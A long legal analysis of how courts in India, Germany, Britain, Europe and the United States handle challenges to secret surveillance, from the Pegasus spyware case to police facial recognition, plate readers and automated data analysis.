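Pegasus is spyware that can take over a phone without any action by its owner, and its Israeli maker, NSO Group, says it sells only to governments. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of some 50,000 phone numbers, nearly 300 of them Indian, that NSO's clients had allegedly selected. Journalists, campaigners and others petitioned India's Supreme Court. India's generous rules on public interest cases gave them standing, but they had trouble establishing the facts. In *Manohar Lal Sharma v. Union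 of India* (2021), the court criticised "half-baked petitions" resting on a few newspaper reports. It took up the case after alleged victims joined it and others filed expert affidavits and research by Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies spyware.

The government filed what it called a limited affidavit. It denied all the allegations in general terms, without admitting or specifically denying that it had used Pegasus, and offered to appoint its own experts. The Solicitor General said that more detail would help terrorists. The judges, who had repeatedly told him that they did not want sensitive information, did not accept his argument as a complete answer. They held that the state does not get a "free pass" whenever it mentions national security. It may withhold information, but it must specifically plead the reason and prove on affidavit that disclosure would do harm.

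This is the most useful passage in Indian law for a claimant facing a plea of secrecy, but the court did not hold the government to it. One journalist's lawyer argued that allegations the government had not specifically denied should count as admitted. The judges accepted only that the petitioners had made out a prima facie case, which was enough to justify an inquiry. They declined to order the Cabinet Secretary to answer on oath, saying this would only cause more delay. They rejected the government's own committee because of the risk of bias and instead appointed three technical experts under a retired judge, R.V. Raveendran. The experts were to find out whether any Indian authority had bought or used Pegasus, against whom and under what law, and could call for any authority's records.

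The committee reported in July 2022. According to the legal news site Bar and Bench, the bench said in court that August that the committee had found malware in five of 29 phones but could not say it was Pegasus. The bench added that the government had not helped. The report is still under seal. At a hearing in April 2025 the petitioners asked for redacted parts, and the Solicitor General objected. Business Standard reported that Justice Surya Kant, who had signed the 2021 order and is now Chief Justice, saw nothing wrong in a country having spyware and thought the question was "against whom it is used". He was willing to let individuals learn whether the report included them, and Verdictum, another legal news site, reported that he told the petitioners to supply names by the next hearing, on 30 July. Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe* (2025) still listed the case as pending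 in July 2025, and no ruling on whether the government used Pegasus appears to have followed.

If the judges had said in 2021 that they would count silence against the government, the government would have had a reason to answer. If it had a real secret to protect, it could have filed its reply for the judges alone.

### What AI adds

The Pegasus petitioners at least had phones for experts to examine, but software that searches databases leaves no trace on anything the claimant owns. The schoolteacher would see only what officials did next, and those officials may not know that a model was involved. If police treat the flag as a tip and then collect ordinary evidence, the flag might never appear in the court file.

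In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that people accused on the basis of data taken from a closed network could complain without admitting that they had used it. The ruling helps people challenge secret programmes, but only to a limited extent, because the prosecution had told the accused where the data came from and someone flagged by a model might never be told.

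Reading the files may not be enough either. An officer who suspects someone usually writes down a reason, but a model that combines hundreds of details about a person's movements may produce only a score. The British tribunal could obtain the schoolteacher's score without learning the reason for it. To find out, it would need a log of the model version, the records the model used and what the officer did with the result. Without that log, even the agency might be unable to reconstruct the decision. Judges could require such logs without making anything public.

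AI may make it easier for claimants to establish standing. If a system scores everyone's records, a claimant can easily meet the Strasbourg condition on scope. The guesswork in *Clapper* about whom the government would target would also largely disappear, as it did for the Verizon customers. The claimant would still have to prove that the system exists and that it covers her.

### Evidence from outside

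Some of that proof is public, such as the tender for a national face-matching system that India's National Crime Records Bureau published in 2019. Policies and inspection reports can help too. In 2023 the British tribunal held that MI5 had unlawfully kept people's data for years, after official oversight had revealed its failings. Leaks have led to more cases than any other source, but they can be hard to authenticate, and the Indian government was right that a phone number's presence on the Pegasus list did not prove that the phone was infected.

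Records requests work best against the police. In August 2026, after a student demonstration in Delhi, the opposition MP A.A. Rahim asked the Supreme Court to stop police facial recognition at peaceful protests. The protesters had the advantage of being able to see the cameras. The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that Rahim's petition relies on a reply to a Right to Information request, in which the Delhi Police said they had carried out no privacy impact assessment. He also asks the court to make the authorities disclose the technology, databases and suppliers. Jain's *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place* (2026) reports that on 3 November the court issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at protest sites.

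The Right to Information Act largely excludes the intelligence agencies it lists, except for information about allegations of corruption or human rights violations. Section 44(3) of the data-protection Act therefore hinders claimants most in police cases. A police force should still have to release a contract price or an error rate, because neither is personal information. But it could now refuse to name the officials who approved a system, or to release the disciplinary record of an officer who misused it, subject to the public-interest override.

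### The case for secrecy and the replies to it

Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. A suspect who learns that an agency is watching him will change his phone. If the agency told innocent people that it had never watched them, anyone it refused to answer could infer that they had been watched, so it answers nobody. AI adds another reason, because people who know which travel patterns trigger a flag can avoid them.

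These reasons justify a closed hearing much better than they justify no hearing. In some British courts a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, sees the secret evidence and argues for the claimant, but generally cannot discuss the case with the claimant after seeing it. If the software flagged the schoolteacher because of weekly trips to a border town, the advocate could not ask her about them and might never learn that her mother lives there.

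India's courts have more often read sealed reports alone, with no one to argue the other side. The Supreme Court criticised that practice in *Madhyamam Broadcasting* (2023), a case about a television channel's licence, and held that judges could appoint an independent lawyer to see the material and argue about whether the state needed to withhold it. The court does not appear to have appointed one for the Pegasus report.

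Judges need far fewer sensitive details to review a challenge to the system as a whole. They could ask how many people the software searches in a year, how many it flags, how many of those flags officers later dismiss, and which rules govern the remaining flags. A suspect could not learn from the answers whether he was on the list.

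## Measuring how far machine analysis intrudes

Suppose the schoolteacher's case reaches a judge, and the government admits that its software searched her records. The judge must then decide how serious the intrusion was. Much of the remaining review depends on the answer, because European courts demand more at each later stage when the intrusion is more serious. A swimming pool needs few rules and little justification to count visitors with a turnstile, but to put a camera in the changing room it would need a detailed law, a strong aim and good evidence that nothing milder would work. If the government can persuade the judge that its software is more like the turnstile, it will probably win even with weak evidence.

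A government can argue in three ways that machine analysis intrudes little. It can say that it already held the data, so analysing them took nothing new from the person concerned. It can say that the computer clears almost everyone within seconds and deletes the result. Or it can accept that each check is a small intrusion but deny that millions of them add up to a large one.

### When the state already holds the data

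Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023) that analysing stored data can be a serious intrusion in its own right. The case concerned Gotham, a program made by the American company Palantir. The state of Hesse bought it for its police in 2017 and called it hessenDATA. In 2018 the state parliament gave it a legal basis, section 25a of the police law. The drafters feared that officers searching separate databases, each with its own rules and users, were missing signs of serious crime. They pointed to the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, which had shown how poorly police forces shared information.

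The platform automatically drew on three police databases, which held criminal investigation records, the files on all police cases and data kept for preventive work. Police also added the contents of seized phones and phone traffic data, including lists of every phone that had used a particular mast. The platform had no direct connection to the internet and used no data from the domestic intelligence services. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 2,000 of these cases involved averting a danger. The other 12,000 involved preventing serious offences before any specific danger had appeared, and the complaint succeeded against this second use. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but had never applied it.

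German constitutional law protects "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide who may use her data and for what. Suppose a woman in Frankfurt witnesses a burglary and gives the police her address and phone number. Years later the software searches her file while looking for links between drug dealers. The court held that this interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, because the police are using the data beyond the occasion for which they collected it, and because the analysis can produce information that no officer collected, such as a pattern in whom she calls and when.

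The German courts already had a rule that police may reuse information from an intrusive measure only if the new purpose is weighty enough that the constitution would let them collect the data again by comparable means. The judges thought this rule might be too weak for analysis software, because it dates from a time when officers linked most data by hand and their working hours limited what they could find out. The software is meant to remove that limit. The judges accepted this as a legitimate aim, but it meant that the analysis needed its own justification.

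The court dealt with suitability and necessity in two sentences, accepting that the software could find things that milder methods could not. The rest of the review was a balancing test, whose outcome depended on how serious the intrusion was.

Its account of what makes an intrusion serious is long and unusually concrete. A system limited to files on suspects intrudes less than one that also takes in witnesses, victims and anyone whose phone was near a crime scene. Excluding biometric data makes the intrusion less serious, as does making officers add each file by hand, because they will add fewer. Connecting the platform to the internet makes it more serious, as do secrecy and a larger number of people affected.

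How deeply an analysis intrudes depends as much on the method as on the data. Looking up a known name in several databases is fairly mild. A search is more intrusive the less it is based on the facts of a case, and searching everyone's records for statistical anomalies is among the most intrusive methods. Software intrudes especially deeply if it rates how dangerous a particular person is, but not if it only maps dangerous places. The court also considered the margin of error, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of checking how the program arrived at a link.

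The court treated self-learning systems, by which it meant AI, as a special risk. Such a system can refine the profiles that police officers use or create new ones, and as it learns, its operators may lose the ability to check its results. The court allowed police to use these systems only with special procedural safeguards, which it did not specify. It held that the statute itself must rule them out for analysis that starts before any identifiable danger exists.

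The permitted reasons for running the software follow from its gravity.

| How grave the analysis is | What it must protect | What must trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, for example profiles of a person's movements or contacts | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state | An identifiable danger |
| Less serious, because the law narrows the data and methods | Interests of considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
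| Less serious, because the law narrows the data and methods | Particularly weighty interests | Something short of an identifiable danger |
| Minor, because it reveals no more than officers could find by hand, or only maps places | Whatever the ordinary rules on reusing data allow | Some concrete ground |

An identifiable danger requires facts about a particular case, and general police experience is not enough. The police must be able to say what kind of incident they expect and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. They must also know enough about the people involved to aim the surveillance mostly at them.

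Hesse's government told the Federal Constitutional Court that its police used their power more narrowly than the statute allowed, running a preventive analysis only where they suspected that someone had already committed a serious offence and expected similar ones to follow. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that it did not want self-learning software. Neither point helped, because the judges assessed the severity of the intrusion by what the wording allowed, which included data mining, AI and danger ratings for individuals, on almost any data. According to the court's press summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), it also made no difference that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

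This way of measuring helps anyone who challenges a secret system, because they can show from the published text how grave the power is. A government that drafts vaguely weakens its own position. An Indian judge who followed this approach would treat a law that doesn't specify methods as permitting all of them. The schoolteacher's case would then look bad for the agency, because its software compares everyone's movements with those of known suspects, and the agency had no facts about her until the software flagged her.

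The German thresholds, however, bind police forces. In an April 2022 judgment on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, the same court let intelligence services start surveillance on weaker grounds because they cannot arrest anyone, but strictly limited what they may pass to the police. An agency like the one in Pune might therefore be allowed to search more freely than the police but face tighter limits on sharing her name.

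The court declared Hamburg's preventive clause void but let Hesse keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the police relied on it. In the meantime, officers in Hesse needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious offence, and had to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to explain in writing, each time, why the conditions were met and why the data suited the purpose. They could not use data from phone tapping, bugged homes, remote searches of computers, undercover agents or similarly intrusive methods. The power to use the software against a specific danger remained in force.

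The complainants had properly argued only that the trigger for preventive analysis was too low. The court therefore did not examine whether the two states had adequate controls for self-learning systems or kept to the limits on reusing data.

### Scans that end in deletion

A camera that reads number plates checks each one against a list of wanted vehicles. If there is no match, the software deletes the plate immediately, and the driver never knows. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this does not interfere with the driver's rights. On 18 December 2018, in a motorist's case against Bavaria's plate readers, the court reversed its position and held that it does.

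The 2018 decision held that the check affects every driver whose plate the police read, whatever the result, because the police want to check all the cars and the check works by clearing the innocent ones. This differs from a machine accidentally picking up the wrong signal and discarding it. The judges added that people in a free society should be able to travel without the state registering them at random and making them account for their honesty.

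Under this finding, plate readers remained lawful if the police could justify them, which was fairly easy. The checks had to protect interests of at least considerable weight, and the police needed a reason for running them at a particular place and time. The court struck down the Bavarian rules only in part. In its 2023 judgment, it cited the 2018 one for the point that an intrusion is less severe when the matching takes seconds and a non-match has no consequences.

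If the court had kept to its 2008 view, software that checks a whole country's travel records would interfere only with the rights of the people it flags. Nobody else could object, and a judge assessing how many people the system affected would count very few.

English judges reached a similar view in the case of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, once near a Christmas shopping street and once at a protest. The trial court held that live facial recognition interferes with private life even though the software almost immediately deletes the biometric data of people who are not on the watchlist. The police did not appeal that point. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the police had lacked an adequate legal basis for using the cameras. It also took the opposite view from the German cases on how the number of people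 affected matters.

### One million scans

Bridges had argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everybody the cameras scanned, perhaps 500,000 people in 2017 and 2018, against the benefits. The Court of Appeal refused in paragraph 143, saying that the impact on him was negligible and so was the impact on each other passer-by in the same position. It added that a trivial impact on one person does not become weightier because others suffer it too, since this "is not a question of simple multiplication." The police had already lost on the legal basis, so the court did not need to decide the point, but later judges will probably follow its reasoning.

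Suppose a police force scans the faces of one million different people in a year. The software finds 50 wanted people, whom officers arrest. It also wrongly flags one person in every 10,000, so officers stop and question 100 people in the street. Officers do not stop the other 999,850, and the software deletes their data.

Under the Court of Appeal's approach, the intrusion on 999,850 passers-by counts about as much as the intrusion on one of them, so the force's 50 arrests easily outweigh it. If the force scans ten million faces the next year, it makes 500 arrests, and the intrusion on passers-by still counts about as much as the intrusion on one person. Something must be wrong with this approach, because it makes scanning easier to justify the more people the police scan.

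The court weighed the arrests from all the scans against the intrusion of a single scan. A judge could instead compare the two per scan, weighing a negligible intrusion against a 1 in 20,000 chance of an arrest, or compare the total intrusion with the total number of arrests. Both methods are consistent, and under either one, making the system ten times larger would not make it easier to justify.

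Paragraph 143 covers people in Bridges's position, whom the software did not flag. It does not extend to the 100 people whom officers stop, because being questioned by police in the street is more than a negligible impact. So even a judge who refuses to multiply negligible harms has to ask how many people the police scan, because that number and the error rate together determine how many suffer a larger harm.

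The Court of Appeal had good reason to distrust multiplying a small harm by the number of people affected. If the million scans led to one kidnapped child, hardly anyone would say that enough deleted scans could outweigh her life, but a judge who simply added up small harms would have to say so at some number. The German court avoids this problem because it doesn't add up harms. It treats an intrusion as graver when more people are affected, and requires a stronger reason for a graver intrusion. It would allow the million scans to find a kidnapped child but not to find people with unpaid parking fines. However, the court never says how much each extra thousand people adds, so two German judges could place the same system on different rows of the table.

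The million scans could also fall on far fewer people. A camera at a station entrance might scan 2,000 commuters twice a day for 250 working days, which makes a million. If the software deletes every scan, the effect on each commuter would probably still be small under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, though Bridges complained of only two occasions. If the police keep the scans, they have a year's record of when 2,000 people left home and came back. The German court would treat that as a movement profile and so a serious interference. The Court of Appeal's reasoning would not cover such a record, since the police in Cardiff had deleted the data.

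### The American rule on long-term tracking

American courts add up intrusions on one person over time when they decide whether the police carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. If there was no search, the Amendment requires nothing of the police, no matter how many people they watched.

For a long time, following a car on public roads did not count as a search, because anyone could see the car. In *Knotts* (1983) the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a radio beeper that police had hidden in a container of chemicals, but left open whether "dragnet type law enforcement practices" might need to be treated differently. *Carpenter* (2018) concerned 127 days of records showing which masts a robbery suspect's phone had used, about 101 locations a day. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. Although a single record revealed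 little about the suspect, months of them provided what the Court called "an intimate window into a person's life".

The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police got Google to hand over an hour of location data from around the time of the crime for phones within 150 metres, and then more data on a shorter list of phones. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. Six of the nine justices disagreed, partly because the police were choosing their hours from a database that covered everyone all the time. Google's records were also more detailed than those in *Carpenter*, with about 720 locations a day, each accurate to about twenty metres. The majority decided only that there had been a search. As the National Constitution Center's *Justices say police access to geofence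 data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* explains, it sent the question of whether the warrant made the search reasonable back to the appeals court.

On 1 October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, applied this to number plates in *United States v. Kyle*. Flock Safety runs a national network of plate-reading cameras whose records police can search. In May a Tulsa County deputy noticed Melisa Kyle's Californian plate and looked up her car. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he found 50 sightings across several states over about a month, stopped her, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he had entered "traffic violation" as his reason for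 the lookup before seeing one, though in Smalley's account he had already watched her change lanes without signalling.

Hill held that the warrantless lookup was an unconstitutional search and excluded the drugs from evidence. She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but was troubled that the police could record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and use the records later for any purpose. She described this as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice", taking up the question that *Knotts* left open. Her ruling does not bind other courts.

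Most judges have gone the other way. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a federal court in Virginia upheld a city network of 176 cameras. According to Coin Center's *Flock is different*, the cameras stood in 75 clusters, which the judge thought did not capture anything close to the whole of a driver's movements. He also warned against extending the holding indiscriminately. The case is now on appeal. According to court filings quoted in Schneier's *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (2025), the cameras recorded Lee Schmidt's car 526 times between mid-February and early July, or roughly 110 times a month. That is more than twice as often as the search found Kyle, so the number of sightings cannot explain why she won and he lost. The cases differed in other ways. Kyle's sightings spanned several states, and she objected to a particular search, while Schmidt sued over the network itself.

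In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a federal judge in Ohio called the question "close and difficult" before admitting license plate records in a case about ten robberies. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's nearly 500 cameras. Nishar and Crocker (2026), writing in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* for the group that helped bring the San Jose case, say the group will appeal.

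By November, Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, read the recent cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. That seems early, since many rulings still stand on the other side. But several of those came before *Chatrie* and relied mainly on the argument that the cameras capture only part of a person's movements, which is weaker now that two hours of phone data are enough. Coin Center also rightly points out that people can leave a phone at home, while the law requires drivers to display their plates.

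Cases in which an agency analyses records it already holds are harder, because the Fourth Amendment mostly concerns how the government gets information. The closest American precedent concerns section 702, the foreign surveillance power that the claimants in *Clapper* challenged unsuccessfully. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court held that searching messages the government has already collected under that power is a separate event, which must satisfy the Fourth Amendment on its own. In December 2024, the trial judge ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches of Agron Hasbajrami's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she did not exclude the evidence.

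## Testing the legal basis of police facial recognition

After deciding how serious an intrusion is, a judge considers legality, which requires a public law clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. A camera that identifies faces needs more precise rules than one that only films.

*Gillan v. the United Kingdom* (2010) illustrates an arbitrary power. A terrorism statute let police in designated areas stop and search people without suspicion. In 2003 officers near an arms fair in London used it on a student, Kevin Gillan, and a journalist, Pennie Quinton. Official guidance covered how to search people but not whom to choose. Britain's highest court accepted the power, but the Strasbourg court held that it violated Article 8 because an officer could stop anyone on a hunch.

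Courts often decide surveillance cases at this stage, without weighing the intrusion against its benefits. If the rules are inadequate, the intrusion is unlawful whatever its benefits, so the judge need not decide how much crime the cameras prevent. Losing at this stage is also less serious for a government, since it can usually write better rules and keep its cameras.

### The missing rules in Bridges

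Ed Bridges won his case against South Wales Police because rules were missing. The next English judgment on live facial recognition, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), gives a full account of what was missing.

The police had a common-law power to use the cameras. The trial court held that officers' duty to prevent and detect crime was enough without a special statute, because using the software does not involve entering anyone's home or touching anyone. Rules on how to use the cameras came from the Data Protection Act 2018, a national code of practice on surveillance cameras, and the force's own policies.

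The Court of Appeal found that none of these rules settled who could be on the watchlist or where the cameras could go. The categories of suspects, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people were clear, but the force could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean anyone of interest to an officer. No document gave criteria for choosing a location. Data-protection law didn't settle these questions either, because it required only that a deployment be necessary for a proper law enforcement purpose.

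Bridges had proposed much stricter limits at his trial. He wanted cameras used only where police reasonably suspected that a wanted person might be present, only at places such as airports and large public gatherings, and only to look for serious criminals. Neither court thought the law had to include them. The judges declined to write a policy for the police, but they called the instant deletion of unmatched faces crucial and indicated that any future policy should require it.

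### A protester in the Moscow metro

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on police facial recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for holding a one-man demonstration without giving notice.

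Glukhin said officers told him the metro's face-recognition cameras had found him. The government neither clearly admitted nor denied it. The judges accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly, and because Russian law did not require officers to record their use of the software or tell anyone about it.

Russia's data-protection law let the state process biometric data without consent in connection with the administration of justice. The European Court of Human Rights read this as covering any kind of court proceedings, including a case over a protester's cardboard figure. The court found no limits on when police could use the technology or whom they could look for, and no safeguards such as prior authorisation or independent supervision. It strongly doubted that these rules were clear enough to count as law.

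The judges could have stopped at legality, but they went on to necessity and decided the case on that. Glukhin had endangered nobody and his offence was minor, and they held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society. This gives later claimants more than a ruling on legality would have, because Russia could have answered such a ruling by passing a precise law on tracking protesters through the metro. In practice, Russia had left the Convention in September 2022 and had no intention of obeying either kind of ruling.

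### London's rewritten policy

On 23 February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of gang violence, with his brother. The brother, who had allegedly injured Thompson, was wanted for breaching bail. The officers doubted the match but made Thompson prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes. Its director, Silkie Carlo, joined Thompson in suing the Metropolitan Police.

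The claim, issued in May 2024, challenged the policy in force at the time of the stop. The force asked for time to finish a review, published a new policy on 11 September and paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their complaint about the old policy. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the change. The lawsuit probably influenced the new policy, but the force had already decided on the review in March, ten weeks before the claim. The group also slightly overstates how much the police gave up. The new policy drops the broad watchlist category for victims, but police can still add a victim of serious crime to a watchlist if they have specific intelligence about where that person will be.

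The remaining claim was about the new policy, which allows live facial recognition only for the purposes below. Each purpose has its own rules on where police can use the technology and whom they can look for.

| Why | Where | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects in the hotspot's main types of crime, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, supervised offenders |
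| Missing person hotspot | As above | Everyone the force is looking for as missing |
| Protecting infrastructure or a threatened public event | Within about 300 metres, or near its transport access points | People with terrorism convictions, suspects who threaten public safety, people banned from the area, and others |
| Specific intelligence about a person | Where the intelligence places the person | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, some victims |

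Most of the argument concerned crime hotspots. The force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner and about ten hectares in area. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they occurred on, and adjusts the score for the neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command unit.

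This test is precise but relative. If a command unit has 1,000 hexagons, 250 of them will be in the top quarter for crime, and the same 250 will still qualify if crime halves in every hexagon. Another 250 could in theory qualify because their crime is rising fastest, even if it is rising from almost nothing.

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated for the claimants that police could choose sites across 85% of London, including access routes. The police replied that he had included back gardens and the Thames. When he counted only roads, tracks and paths, he got 62%. The police put the hotspots at 25% of London, and the parts of them where a camera could be placed at 7.6% of London. The 7.6% figure makes the area available to police look much smaller than it is, because it compares usable street space in the hotspots with all the land in London, including houses. Most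 of London outside the hotspots is also private land or water, so if usable space is spread evenly, the hotspots contain about a quarter of it. The wording "and/or" in the definition may explain most of the remaining gap between the two sides, since Utley's figure for the hotspots alone was 47%, close to the 50% that two quarters of London would cover if they didn't overlap.

The judges thought all this irrelevant and refused to admit Utley's reports. They held that there was "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. A policy could set clear rules even if it covered most of a city, or leave decisions to an officer's whim even if it covered a single street. The choice of the top quarter instead of the top tenth was a policy decision that the claimants had not challenged.

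Thompson and Carlo also objected that the police could identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which they compared to the hunches in *Gillan*. The judges took the phrase to mean the whole force's knowledge, used to decide whether an area is in the top quarter. This reading is reasonable, though nobody outside the force can check that knowledge as they could check crime figures.

The claimants' best point was that people on a watchlist might have no connection to the place where the camera is used. A man who lives and steals in south-west London could be on the list for a camera in the north-east. The force's lawyer accepted that this was true of suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders. The judges replied that once a camera is legitimately in place to find some people, adding more names does not intrude further on innocent passers-by. That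 seems wrong, because the judgment also records a test in which a list ten times longer produced about ten times as many false matches. In 2023 and 2024 the force's lists held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names.

The policy also requires a senior officer to consider proportionality before every deployment. The officer must ask whether a less intrusive method would work and take account of sensitive places, such as clinics, schools and places of worship, and of the effect on protests. The claimants argued that this merely told officers to obey the law, but the judges found the guidance practical and detailed enough to be a real safeguard. Under the policy, deployments become harder to justify as they affect more people, which the Court of Appeal had not been willing to say in *Bridges*.

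On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. It did not consider whether the scanning was proportionate, because the claimants did not "raise any issue regarding justification or proportionality" (paragraph 15). Big Brother Watch counts 4.2 million faces scanned in London in the previous year, and no judge has weighed that number against the arrests. William Page, a law lecturer writing on Inforrm, calls the claimants' case surprisingly narrow. Their lawyers may have thought a wider case hopeless, given the Court of Appeal's view that a scan has a negligible effect on a passer-by. Thompson's own stop affected him much more than that, but the settlement had removed it from the case.

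Page lists other points that the judgment leaves open. The claimants barely argued that the cameras are used more in areas where ethnic minorities live. They had evidence that the force reused the same watchlist in different places, but the judges said this concerned how police applied the policy, not whether it was clear. The court also refused to consider fixed cameras, saying it would have to speculate. That is an odd reason, since police had been running fixed cameras in Croydon for about three months by the hearing, and the camera trial was over by the date of judgment.

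### The appeal and the promised statute

Thompson immediately said he would appeal, and Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* quotes Carlo as saying they both planned to. Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports of permission to appeal or of a hearing.

In June, two months after the judgment, Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported police plans to use live facial recognition more widely. In July, a House of Lords committee asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why police were extending the technology to fixed cameras before Parliament had legislated. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*, she answered that a legal basis already existed,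 and that a new framework was needed so that all 43 forces would use the technology consistently.

On 4 November the government announced what the framework would contain. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the existing rules a "patchwork". It promises a code of practice, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A specific law would let officers use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be present in the area. Bridges asked for a stricter version of this limit, which the courts did not think necessary. Parliament may now give him part of what he asked for, but how much depends on the drafting, since wanted people "could" be present on almost any busy street.

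The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the law would also cover other public bodies. None of this is in force. The Police Reform Bill, which is to carry the framework, had not reached Parliament when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded on 17 November. He supported the plan, but in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

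### The Indian petitions

India has no judgment like *Bridges*. Police in Hyderabad stopped and photographed the activist S.Q. Masood during the 2021 lockdown, and he challenged the use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court. In January 2022 the court asked the state to respond, but no ruling appears to have followed.

The newer petitions concern police facial recognition at Jantar Mantar, the site in central Delhi where the authorities allow demonstrations. Petitioners filed them in the summer of 2026 in the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court, with A.A. Rahim's going to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court has only issued notice, and neither court appears to have decided anything by early December.

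Legality should be the petitioners' strongest point. *Puttaswamy* requires a law behind every intrusion on privacy, and no Indian statute appears to set out when police may scan a crowd, whom they may look for or what happens to everyone else's facial data. Delhi Police acquired its face-matching software in 2018 to trace missing children, during a case in the Delhi High Court. By December 2019 it was using the software to screen the crowd at a rally by the prime minister. An English judge would have trouble finding any rule there on whom police may look for or where they may use the software. The petitioners could also cite *Glukhin* to argue that even a clear rule should not allow police to track peaceful protesters.

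The government would most likely cite the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 as the legal basis. The Act lets police take "measurements", including photographs and iris scans, from convicts and people they arrest, and lets a magistrate order anyone to give them for an investigation. The National Crime Records Bureau keeps the records for 75 years and can share them with any law enforcement agency. Once all appeals are over, it must destroy the records of anyone with no previous conviction who was released without trial or acquitted, unless a court orders otherwise.

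This Act gives police a lawful collection of face images to match against, but it contains nothing about cameras in public places. The Austrian data protection authority rejected a similar argument in July, holding that a general permission to process a police file did not authorise face matching. The Act also contains nothing about the students at Jantar Mantar whom police had never arrested, although the cameras would have to scan their faces to find those police had arrested.

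Harshit Goel, a lawyer, challenged the Act in the Delhi High Court in April 2022, soon after Parliament passed it, and another challenge followed in 2026. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act is constitutional. If a court struck it down, police would lose their clearest authority for keeping many of the photographs that face-matching software needs.

### Whether an exemption weakens the state's defence

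A government defending surveillance at this stage has to show the judge what limits apply. British police could rely on data-protection law for some of them. The Data Protection Act 2018 required South Wales Police to have a proper purpose, limit how long it kept data and assess the risks to people's rights in advance, and a regulator could check that it did. The Court of Appeal treated these protections as an important part of the legal framework. In July, when asked how far the new law would reach, the Home Secretary also mentioned data-protection duties among the existing rules.

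The Indian intelligence agency that flagged the schoolteacher could not do this, because its lawyers cannot cite an Act that does not apply to it. The exemption usually saves the agency some paperwork, but it could also cause the agency to lose the case.

The English cases give this argument only moderate support. Data law applied to the police in both Cardiff and London, but the police lost in Cardiff and won in London because their rules differed on whom they could look for and where. Data law had not supplied those rules in either city. An exempt agency with precise published rules on whom it may search for could therefore do better in court than a police force that obeys data law but has no such rules. Britain's intelligence agencies are largely exempt from data law, but a separate surveillance statute, with codes of practice and a commissioner, sets limits for them. *Glukhin* supports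 the argument more strongly, because the loose wording of the exception in Russia's data law was among the judges' reasons for doubting that there was a proper law.

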